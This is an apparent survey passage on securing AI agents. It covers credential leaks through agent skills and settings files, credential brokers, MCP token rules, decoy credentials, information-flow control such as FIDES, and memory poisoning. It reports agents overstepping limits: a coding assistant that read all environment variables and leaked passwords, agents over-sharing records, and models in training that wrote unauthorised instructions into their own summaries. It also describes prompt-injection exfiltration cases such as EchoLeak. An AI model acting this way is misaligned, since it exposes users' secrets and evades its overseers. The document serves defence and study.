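During propagation, ordinary features copy the secret into the conversation history, logs, long-term memory, generated code and error messages. For example, secrets ended up in the local settings file used by the "Don't Ask Again" feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in copies of the file in public repositories, and another 1,160 in shared settings, earlier versions of projects and saved chat transcripts.

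The trigger is whatever leads the agent to disclose or misuse the secret. Researchers have mostly studied planted instructions, but an ordinary mistake can have the same result. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs, and leaked live passwords. Over 10 sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed production passwords and HR tokens. A defence against prompt injection would not have prevented this, because no one had planted any instructions.

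Execution is the use of the credential. The service does whatever the credential permits, which in Cline's case was publishing software under the company's name. Persistence means the credential keeps working after the agent's session ends, until it expires or somebody revokes it.

Kenney and colleagues argue that a system can prevent most introduction and propagation by never giving the agent a reusable secret. That alone does not limit execution or persistence, which depend on what the credential permits and how long it lasts.

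### Leaks in 17,022 agent skills

Much of the evidence on how agents leak secrets comes from skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. A skill's scripts often run on the user's computer, where they can read the same files and environment variables as the user's other programs. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026.

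To narrow the sample, Chen and colleagues first used a keyword search to pick out skills that mentioned credentials. They then used other software to look for instructions to handle a secret, and for code that passed one to a print statement, a file or the network. This left 3,156 skills. They ran each one with Claude Code in an isolated environment containing fake credentials, which they had marked so that they could trace any leak to a particular skill.

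Each skill ran three times on a normal task and three times on content with planted instructions. A skill went to manual review if at least two of the normal runs, or at least one of the runs with planted instructions, showed signs of a leak. Three reviewers checked the 1,427 flagged skills and cleared 907, because many skills have to send a key to the service it belongs to.

The remaining 520 skills, about 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 security issues. Chen and colleagues judged 83 of these skills malicious. The other 437 leaked secrets through their developers' carelessness, some in more than one way.

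| Developer's mistake | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing a secret in printed or other output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Writing a secret into code, documentation or configuration | 249 | 107 |
| Passing a secret insecurely, for example on the command line | 110 | 77 |
| Leaving a secret in temporary files or command history | 5 | 5 |

Program output, mostly from debug logging, accounts for 73.5% of the issues due to carelessness and about 59% of all 1,708 issues. Developers often print a value to check that a program works, and normally only the person at the keyboard sees it. But agent software adds whatever a script prints to the model's context, as it does with other tool results. A user's question or an instruction on a web page can then get the model to reveal a printed token. One skill for Google Workspace exposed its login tokens this way.

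Chen and colleagues classify 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) as exploitable because they leaked a credential while running. They call this normal execution, but 237 of the 520 qualified only because of the runs with planted instructions. The other 54 skills had secrets in their published code, which anyone could read without running the skills.

The true share of leaking skills may be higher than 3.1%, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could lose track of a secret that moved from one variable to another. But the study covers only one marketplace and counts every skill equally, however few people use it.

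Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove recognisable credentials from printed output before the model reads it. That would catch keys with a known format but could miss an ordinary-looking password. Deleting a secret from published code is also not enough, because after developers did so, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of their projects. To make those copies harmless, the owner has to revoke the credential at the service that issued it.

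### How a credential broker works

With a credential broker, the agent never has the secret, so there is much less to catch in its output. Suppose an agent needs to read bug reports on GitHub:

1. An administrator stores a GitHub token in the broker, along with the destination where the broker may send it.
2. The agent receives the name of the connection, such as `github`, but not the token.
3. The agent's tool call names the connection and describes the request.
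4. The broker, which runs outside the agent's process, compares the request's destination with the stored one.
5. If they match, the broker adds the token and sends the request.
6. The broker returns GitHub's response to the agent.

If the agent follows planted instructions to reveal the token, it cannot do so because it does not have the token. If it follows instructions to send a request to an attacker's website, the broker does not add the token because the destination does not match. An assistant that read every environment variable, as in Udinmwen's report, would find no passwords for the services behind the broker.

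The broker also has to keep the secret out of what it returns and records. For example, an error message that repeats the original request could carry the token into the agent's context. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing login details from logs and recording only the name of the connection and the policy decision.

### A test of one broker by its makers

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested such a broker, their company's Corvic Security Vault. They ran code in the product's sandbox and made 16 checks, each with an expected result set in advance. All 16 results were as expected.

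The code logged in to GitHub through the broker without holding a token. It found no credentials in its environment variables, at 12 locations where programs commonly store them, or in its own copy of the request. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive got no token, and neither did OpenAI's service, even while the GitHub connection was active. Because the GitHub login worked, a lack of network access does not explain the absence of leaks.

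Another connection, to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic data service, failed. An administrator had configured the broker to send the key in the request header, but the service expects it as a URL parameter. No key leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from the 16 security checks. Such failures still matter for security because a frustrated user may paste the key into the chat.

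The test is evidence that the product worked as designed in two simple set-ups. It did not cover redirects, token renewal or a trusted destination that an attacker has taken over. An independent test with persistent attackers would be more informative.

Kenney and colleagues also scored several threats with and without the broker. They rated likelihood and impact from one to five, based on their own judgement rather than measurements, and multiplied the two.

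| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into the prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The agent's code finds a credential on its machine | 20 | 4 |
| A credential goes to the wrong website | 20 | 4 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| The agent follows planted instructions | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The low score for pasted secrets depends on people using the connection instead of pasting keys into the chat, because a broker cannot take back a key once someone has pasted it.

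### A separate broker for each agent

Maiti's design for the healthcare company places a broker beside each agent. The agent runs in a container, an isolated package of software, and the broker runs in a second container, called a sidecar, that holds the agent's keys. The agent sends a request without a key to a local address. The sidecar adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. It also limits how many requests the agent can make, how large they are and where they go. Separate network rules block connections to any destination not on the agent's list.

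Both designs hide the key in the same way, but an attacker who breaks into one sidecar gets only one agent's keys, whereas a central vault may hold keys for many agents and customers. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications. The company detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their applications, and advised affected users to replace them.

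Sidecars reduce this concentration but give the company more brokers to configure and update. That could be a problem, since Maiti found that the company's machines already had different software versions and inconsistent security settings.

The paper covers 90 days of work to secure the nine agents, but the sidecar was still part of a planned migration. The machines the company had secured by then stored their keys in files with tighter permissions, so the reported improvements do not measure how well the sidecar works.

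### Misusing access without having the secret

A broker protects the secret but not the access it provides. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent with a GitHub token that uploads code to a public repository because of text planted in a project's introductory file. With a broker, the agent could still request the same upload, and the broker would add the token because GitHub is the correct destination. The broker would then be a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story, using its authority to carry out a stranger's instruction.

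Permissions for the current task can block the upload before it reaches the broker. Restrictions on the credential itself still apply if the task check fails or the credential leaks.

| Restriction on the credential | What it prevents | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Actions outside the listed permissions | Misuse a permitted action |
| Short lifetime | Use after the token expires | Act before it expires |
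| One named service | Use of the token at other services | Misuse it at the named service |
| Proof of a private key | Use of a copied token without the key | Act through the agent, or steal the key too |
| Approval of one operation | Any other operation | Persuade the user to approve a harmful one |

A scope is a permission attached to a token, such as reading a project without changing it. The available scopes depend on the service. If the service has only one permission for all uploads, for example, a token that allows uploads to a private project also allows them to a public one, and another check has to distinguish the two. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, so that an agent that only reads never uses a credential that can also write.

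A short lifetime matters most once a token has leaked. Cline's attacker could use the publishing token eight days after the disclosure because it had neither expired nor been successfully revoked. Cline has since switched to publishing with short-lived credentials issued for a release, so there is no permanent publishing token to steal.

### Tokens for one service under the Model Context Protocol

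A token can name its audience, the service that should accept it. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol's authorization specification requires the client to specify which MCP server it wants a token for, and requires the server to reject any token meant for another service.

The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to another service. Suppose a calendar server received a user's token and passed it to a mail service. The mail service could mistake the calendar server for the client and record the wrong source for the request in its logs. A thief who stole the token from the calendar server could also use it to read the user's mail. The calendar server must instead obtain a separate token for the mail service.

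The confused deputy problem can also arise when an MCP server connects many clients to an outside service under a single identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may not ask for approval again. A malicious client could then gain access through the approval the user gave for a different client. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask the user to approve each client before forwarding that client to the outside service's login.

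These rules have a large gap because authorization is optional in MCP and the specification's login process covers only servers that communicate over the web. For a local server that exchanges text directly with the client, the specification advises taking credentials from the environment, the kind of place where the coding assistant in Udinmwen's report found live passwords. A local server therefore needs other protection, such as a broker or a sandbox that keeps the agent from reading the server's environment.

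### When one agent delegates to another

MCP's rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets users give an application access to their data without sharing a password. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that OAuth was not designed to efficiently handle agents that delegate to other agents. Each delegation should narrow the permissions, but an agent that passes on its own token gives the next agent everything the token allows.

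Token exchange, an extension to OAuth, offers one solution. In the invoice case from Surapani and colleagues, a second agent made a payment because the first had not passed on its read-only limit. With token exchange, the first agent would present its token to the authorization server, which issues tokens, and request a new one for the second agent. The new token could allow only reading invoices, work only at the mail service, and name both the user and the agent acting for them. The payment service would reject it. The standard permits these limits, but whether they are imposed depends on the authorization server's policy.

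Several proposals put more information about the delegation into the credential. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a signed credential that identifies the agent, its user, and the permissions and circumstances the delegation covers. *AIP* (2026) uses a signed token for a single MCP call and a longer, chained token when work passes through several agents. Agents can narrow the chained token's permissions without contacting the authorization server, and the token records completed work.

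A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a set of signed statements that a service can verify. Agentic JWT, a draft standard from early 2026, ties each action to a verifiable record of what the user intended and, optionally, to a step in a workflow. A payment service could use that record to refuse a payment when the user had asked only for a summary. This protection depends on the accuracy of the recorded intent, and the agent still holds the token, so the token can leak.

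### Approving one operation at a time

Yu and colleagues argue that an agent should never have reusable authority, which they define as the ability to cause more than one operation at a service. A stolen token usually gives this ability even if its scope is narrow. Their protocol, SUDP (Secret-Use Delegation Protocol), uses a broker and has the user approve each operation.

The agent proposes an exact operation, such as uploading one file to a particular project. The user reviews it on a trusted device and signs an approval with a passkey or similar login method. The approval contains a digest of the operation and a one-time value, so nobody can reuse it or apply it to a different operation. It also carries the key that unlocks the stored secret. The broker checks the approval, unlocks the secret, performs the operation and returns only the result to the agent.

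The broker cannot decrypt the secret without the approval, so a thief who copies its storage gets only encrypted data. This would limit the harm from a breach of a central vault.

The table gives some of Yu and colleagues' ratings of existing designs and their own, based on public documentation.

| Design | Secret protected if an attacker controls the agent? | Approval tied to a specific operation? |
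|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token held by the agent | No | No |
| HashiCorp Vault's pattern for agents | No | No |
| Claude Agent SDK proxy | Partly | No |
| Aegis, a credential proxy | Yes | No |
| Agentic JWT | No | Partly |
| SUDP | Yes | Yes |

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP has six of the seven security properties they define. The seventh, protecting a secret in the broker's memory while it is in use, requires special hardware. The protocol adds less than a millisecond of processing to each call, but a person may need much longer to read and approve the operation. Another agent can approve it instead, which saves time but makes security depend on that agent's judgement.

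### Decoy credentials

A broker does not detect theft, and some real secrets may remain in the context because an old tool needs them there. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) try to detect theft by adding decoy credentials to the text the model reads. Software generates these decoys to look like real keys, but they have no legitimate use. If one appears in the agent's output, somebody has probably tried to steal a credential.

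Suppose the context contains m real credentials and k decoys, and an attacker takes one at random. The chance of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β),

where β is the probability that the detector misses a leaked decoy. With one real credential, nine decoys and a miss rate of 1%, the chance is about 89%. It can fall to zero if the context reveals which credential is real, for instance through a note saying which key opens the database.

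Decoys work better with a broker. If the broker keeps all real secrets out of the context, m is zero and the chance of detection rises to 99% in this example. The attacker also gets nothing useful from the 1% of leaks that the detector misses.

In Chauhan and Revankar's tests, the detector caught 99% of cases where the agent leaked a decoy. On a broader set of attacks from public benchmarks, it caught only 30%, with no false alarms. Text searches are less reliable when the leaked secret has been altered.

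Adding other monitors raised detection on the broader set to 94%, with false alarms on 1.8% of harmless requests. One of these monitors examines the model's internal activity, so it can't be used when the developer provides access only to the model's output. In 50 artificial conversations where the attacker extracted information over many turns, decoys alone caught 6% of the attacks, while a monitor that kept a running total of estimated leakage caught 90%. Chauhan and Revankar created the conversations themselves and describe these results as preliminary.

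The prototype does not check the arguments of tool calls, which is a serious omission because an agent can send a secret in an email or a web request without showing it to the user. Chauhan and Revankar recommend checking arguments for decoys before a call runs, and an enforcement point could do this and block any call that contains one. An organisation can also register a decoy with a real service, which raises an alarm when someone tries to log in with it. This alarm works even if the agent's monitors missed the leak, but it comes after the theft, so the organisation still has to find and revoke any real credentials that leaked with the decoy.

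## Sensitive data in the model's context: output filtering and data-flow rules

A credential broker works because an agent can use a key without reading it. But the agent has to read much of the other sensitive data it handles, such as customer records and private emails, because the user's task depends on their contents. Once such data is in the model's context, anything the agent later writes can reveal it to someone else.

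### Tools return more than the task needs

Many tools return whole records, so an agent can leak sensitive data even when nobody attacks the system. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email the payment date from a transaction log to an auditor. The file reader returns the full record, including the card number and security code, and the agent copies everything into the email.

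Lin and colleagues call this data over-exposure and define it as

data sent − (data the user meant to share ∪ data the task needs).

Researchers tested five agents, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, on 2,337 paths from a tool that reads the user's data to a tool that sends data to others. The agents over-exposed data on 759 paths (32.5%), and in those cases about 80% of the fields they sent were unnecessary and unintended. The requests were written to trigger particular paths, so 32.5% is not the rate in everyday use. A panel of language models decided which fields each task needed.

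Models also put sensitive data in tool calls that don't need it. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B on 20 everyday tasks and found unnecessary sensitive data in 81% to 88% of their tool calls. When the user wanted to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's panic attacks. Explicit privacy instructions lowered the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama. Newer models may do better.

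Data can leave the context in three main ways. The agent can put the data in the arguments of a later tool call, such as the body of an email, or in a message that other people see. It can also write a link or image address that contains the data, and the program that displays the message may contact that address automatically. A check that covers only tool calls will miss this last route, because displaying a message is not a tool call.

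### EchoLeak: an email that exposed a company's data

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails, files and chats.

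An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, the model could follow the instructions and put sensitive data from its context in the URL of an outgoing request. The employee's browser then sent the request without the employee clicking anything. Anything in the context could leak, including the chat history and documents Copilot had retrieved. Copilot had a detector for planted instructions and restrictions on external links and images, but the researchers bypassed them.

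Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft applied the fix in its hosted service, so customers did not have to act. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The remaining risk is harder to assess. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says investigators would need documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences to judge whether the patch was adequate.

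A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from the research agent's server, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and computers might not have seen it. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

Willison (2025) attributes EchoLeak to what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads email can rarely avoid untrusted text, so the remaining options are to keep private data away from the model or to control where that data can go.

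### Requesting fewer fields

If the transaction tool lets the caller choose fields, the agent can request only the payment date, so the card number never enters the context. Trusted software should set the permitted fields along with the task's other permissions, because planted instructions could cause the model to request more fields.

The drawback is that somebody has to predict which fields the task needs. If the auditor's question turns out to depend on the currency, the agent needs another call and perhaps another permission. Limiting fields also does little about free text, because a "notes" field may contain both a delivery time and a medical condition, and the tool can only return or omit the whole field.

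ToolMinimize applies the same principle to outgoing calls. It sits between the agent and the tool and can delete an argument, make it less specific, replace it with a dummy value or shorten it. If a user asks about the weather near their cancer clinic, the software replaces the clinic's name and address with the city. To measure the effect, Li and Xu calculate a privacy cost for each call:

cost = sum over all sensitive items of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity),

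where sensitivity runs from 1 to 4, exposure depends on who operates the tool, and necessity is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it does not. For a weather service with no data agreement, exposure is 1. The clinic's name scores 4 and its street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. With only the city left, the cost is zero.

On 307 calls from the three models, ToolMinimize reduced the measured exposure of sensitive data by 81% to 92%, and all the rewritten arguments remained valid for their tasks. These figures may overstate the improvement because the formula counts only the items that the software detects. The standard detector found only about 43% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses. An optional language-processing component raised this to 74% and added 26 milliseconds. Li and Xu do not try to stop prompt injection, and an attacker who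 picks the recipient may still find the remaining data useful.

### Redacting the result before the model reads it

When a tool can't return less data, software can remove sensitive details from its result. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a design that combines three detectors. One finds details of the person whose record the service is handling, another finds patterns such as phone numbers, and a third recognises names it has not seen before. The software replaces each value with the same placeholder every time it appears, such as `PERSON_1`, and can restore the original after the model has answered. The model can still link sentences about the same person, and the company that runs the model receives the placeholders instead of the original values.

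Redaction removes information that some tasks need. An agent that sees `ADDRESS_1` and `ADDRESS_2` can't tell which customer lives closer to the warehouse. Restoring the values can also leak them, because an email addressed to the wrong person would contain the real names when it was sent.

Detection is far from perfect. On *RedactionBench* (2026), a set of 200 documents, the best systems averaged 0.71, and OpenAI's specialised Privacy Filter scored 0.58. Detection is hard partly because the same detail can be harmless in one setting and private in another. A hospital's name is public, but in a patient's calendar it may reveal a diagnosis, and a search for names and numbers won't catch that.

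### References and separate contexts

The software can also withhold the entire value and give the model a reference to it, much as CaMeL stores the contents of a web page in a variable. The agent can then attach the customer file to an email without reading it, and the software doesn't have to recognise which parts of the file are sensitive.

As with CaMeL, though, many tasks fail because the agent must read a result to choose its next step. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested an agent that received all tool results as references. With GPT-4o, it completed 38% to 57% of tasks in AgentDojo's four environments, compared with 70% to 99% for an ordinary agent. References also don't control where the data goes. When the call runs, the software replaces the reference with the real value, so a misled agent can send a stranger a file it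 has never read.

A separate context recovers some of the lost usefulness. As in CaMeL, a second model without tools reads the file and reports back. This requires an extra model call, and the main agent has to work from the answer instead of the file. The answer can also contain the details that the separation was meant to protect, and free text could reproduce the whole file. Costa and colleagues therefore let the main agent restrict the answer's format. A yes-or-no answer, for example, reveals at most one bit of information about the file.

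*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proposes a more flexible approach, which lets the second model use tools but blocks some of them once it has read untrusted data. Its tests on AgentDojo's Slack tasks provide little evidence about whether this approach is secure, because the models resisted all 105 attacks even with the rules switched off.

Separate contexts are still uncommon in popular agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source agents and found that all four, including one designed mainly for security, put trusted and untrusted data into the same context.

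### Restricting where data may go

The last of these controls leaves the data in the context but limits which recipients and websites the agent can reach. It works only if it covers every way the agent can send data out, as *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) shows by applying its threat-rating method to a particular system.

Van hamme and colleagues consider a developer who runs a booking service and uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails. A malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions, and the agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out. They rate the risk in the default set-up 9, or "very high".

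They then place the agent's command shell in a sandbox with no network connection. This closes one outgoing channel, but the risk stays at 9 because the messaging tool runs outside the sandbox and the agent can still email the records. The agent can also put the records in an image URL, which the developer's chat app loads automatically.

| Outgoing channel | Default set-up | With the sandbox | With the sandbox, a recipient list and link filtering |
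|---|---|---|---|
| Command shell | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Email | Open | Open | Restricted |
| Links and images in replies | Open | Open | Restricted |
| Overall risk | 9, very high | 9, very high | 3, moderate |

The rating falls to 3 only after the developer limits who can receive email and removes addresses containing encoded data from the agent's replies. The chance that the agent follows the planted instructions remains high because it has to read customers' emails. These ratings come from expert judgement on a coarse scale, not from attacks on a running system.

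A list of approved recipients is awkward for this agent because a support service has to answer people who have never written before. Automatically adding everyone who sends an email would also add the attacker. A list of destinations can't solve this, because a customer is allowed to receive their own booking but not anyone else's.

### A permitted read followed by a permitted send

Permissions for individual calls have a similar weakness. Suppose an agent is allowed to read the customer file and email a supplier. A check on each call separately will allow both, even if the email contains the file. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, explains that standard authorization software decides each request independently, so it has no record that the agent read something confidential earlier in the session.

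One remedy is to block all outgoing messages once the agent has read a confidential file. This would prevent the leak, but it would also block an email to a manager who is entitled to see the file. A more precise rule requires information about which data is in the message and who may receive that data.

Information-flow control does this by labeling data and keeping the labels attached as the agent uses it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts it with ordinary access control, which only decides whether an agent may use a resource. The paper recommends using flow control in addition to narrow permissions.

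### How FIDES labels data and checks a call

FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, gives each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written or influenced it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, A and B, the result gets the stricter of each label:

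```
readers of the result = people who may read both A and B
result is trusted     = A is trusted and B is trusted
```

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his unread emails. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has asked about sales. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. A reply based on both therefore has one permitted reader:

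{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent can't send that reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, it could.

The software also labels the model's context. Once the model has read untrusted text, the software treats everything the model writes as untrusted, because it can't determine which parts of the context influenced the output. Giving the model a reference to the text instead of the text itself prevents this.

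The software checks the labels just before a call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, restate the two main rules. An action with serious consequences, such as deleting a file, may run only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. A call that sends data may run if

(the agent decided to send it in a trusted context) OR (every recipient may read the data).

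The first condition lets a user deliberately share private data with someone new. *Flowsh* (2026) explains that data can then reach an unauthorised reader only if no attacker could have influenced the decision. A stricter policy can require both conditions.

### The example task with a customer file

Suppose the web page in the running example announces a product recall. The user asks the agent to summarise it, list the affected customers and email the report to the manager. The user and the manager may both read the customer file. The agent reads the page and the file directly, without references, and the values have these labels:

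| Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| Web page | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Customer file | Trusted | User, manager |
| Manager's address, from the contacts file | Trusted | All employees |
| Report based on the page and the customer file | Untrusted | User, manager |

Now suppose the page also contains instructions to send the customer list to a stranger, and the model follows them. The software makes three decisions:

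| Call | Trusted context? | May the recipient read the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer file | No | Nothing leaves | Allow |
| Email the report to the manager | No | Yes | Allow |
| Email the report to the stranger | No | No | Refuse |

The software refuses the third call because it meets neither condition. It doesn't have to recognise the instructions or find a customer's name in the email.

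Displayed links need the same check, although they are not tool calls. Microsoft suggests treating any link to an unapproved website as a public channel. Under that rule, once the agent had read the customer file, its reply could include such a link only if the context was still trusted.

A less obvious weakness of the first condition is that it can miss accidental disclosure. In the earlier payment date example, the user's request and the transaction log may both be trusted. The rule would then allow the email to the auditor even if the agent had included the card number by mistake. Requiring every recipient to have permission would stop that email, but it would also stop one containing only the date, because the date inherits the log's list of readers. The tool could avoid this by labelling each field separately. Otherwise, a person has to approve the email.

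### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After reviewing the results by hand, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its rules off and none with the rules on. Three attacks still succeeded with the rules on under AgentDojo's own scoring. The reviewers discounted, among others, attacks that did only what the policy allowed, such as sending a harmless message. They had also marked every field where the benchmark places an attack as untrusted, so the test assumes correct labels.

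The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The middle column shows the results when the rules are applied to an ordinary agent that reads everything directly.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
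| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent did badly under the rules in three environments because one untrusted result restricted everything it did afterwards. FIDES's performance dropped less because it kept such results behind references. Travel was different because the policy let many of its tools run in an untrusted context, while GPT-4o often handled references incorrectly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, so current models might narrow the gap further.

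The tendency of strict labels to spread is known as label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates it in multi-agent systems, without using a language model. The paper measures the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had received some. This share fell when all the sensitive tools were given to a few agents, and when the work was divided among more agents. But the number of possible connections to monitor grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Sensitive labels spread even when agents communicated only as the task required, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

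Kolluri and colleagues instead tell the agent about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. For example, it might finish the calls that require a trusted context before it opens an untrusted email. On AgentDojo, their agent completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks without human approval than FIDES did, and it cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The user can also declare an untrusted document trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues decided not to let the user loosen restrictions on private data in a similar way, because whether to share it depends on the particular recipient and purpose.

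The rules also fail if the labels are missing. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the software treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the customer database, the agent can send its contents anywhere, unless other labelled data in the context prevents it. Treating unlabelled results as untrusted and private would be safer but would block more work until developers had labelled every tool.

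Even complete labels track only the data, not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent emails the legal department only when a customer's file mentions a lawsuit, anyone who sees that an email was sent learns something about the file. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that a refusal can also reveal information. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such indirect leaks because that would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private.

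## Planted content in memory and configuration files: integrity checks

FIDES checks labels while the agent works, but it does not carry them over into the notes an agent writes for later, as Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage*. Many agents keep such notes, and coding agents also read a file of standing rules when they start work on a project. If planted content gets into either place, the agent reads it in later sessions as though the user or the developer had written it.

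Suppose the web page in the running example gives a false address for the user's manager. The agent sends the summary to the right person but saves the false address in its memory. A week later, the user asks it to send the manager a contract, and the agent takes the address from its memory. The page is no longer in the context, so a detector that scans the context for planted text will find nothing.

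### How planted content gets into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes into an agent's memory. The agent may obey retrieved text that tells it to remember something. The developer's instructions may tell it to save whatever seems important. When the context fills up or a session ends, the model may compress the conversation into a summary (compaction). Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. A planted step in a procedure is especially harmful because the agent repeats it in every similar task.

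Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Planted content reached memory in 34% of cases for OpenClaw and 67% for Hermes. Once there, it affected a later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Since the model was the same, the gap comes from the surrounding software. Hermes saves content more readily and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw's model has to search for an entry.

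Two other benchmarks from 2026 follow planted content into later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) joins AgentDojo tasks into sequences and adds planted text to a single tool result in the first session. With GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems, the planted text caused the attacker's intended behaviour in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs. Four of the five systems stored the planted content almost every time, but they differed widely in how often they retrieved it.

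*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. Planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and the attack succeeded from start to finish in 50.3%. The largest drop was between recalling the content (76.1%) and acting on it (53.7%). These rates are not comparable with those from MemoryDojo because in some MemSecBench cases the attacker gives the agent instructions directly, which an outsider who can only send an email could not do.

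Such problems also occur outside benchmarks. Dash and colleagues cite incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an attack called MEMGHOST, in which an email planted false memories in an assistant. According to the report, even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved the false memories 49% of the time.

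In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case that involved no attacker. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that some models in training wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries they would use to continue a long task. OpenAI found 27 such summaries in one training run of an unreleased model, and at least one of the false instructions changed later behaviour. Software that trusts every summary because the agent wrote it would miss this problem.

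### Why a check on the current call comes too late

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses the term "laundering" for the loss of a memory entry's origin. It can happen when the agent rewrites a web page in its own words, when a trusted tool repeats an attacker's text, or when several planted documents agree and so appear to confirm a fact. When the agent later proposes a call, the enforcement point can trace the argument to the agent's memory but no further, because the software did not keep the origin information that was available when the agent wrote the entry.

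Detectors are also weak here, because a planted fact can look exactly like a real one. In tests by Dash and colleagues, PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable instructions or similar signs, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary information. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks did not help.

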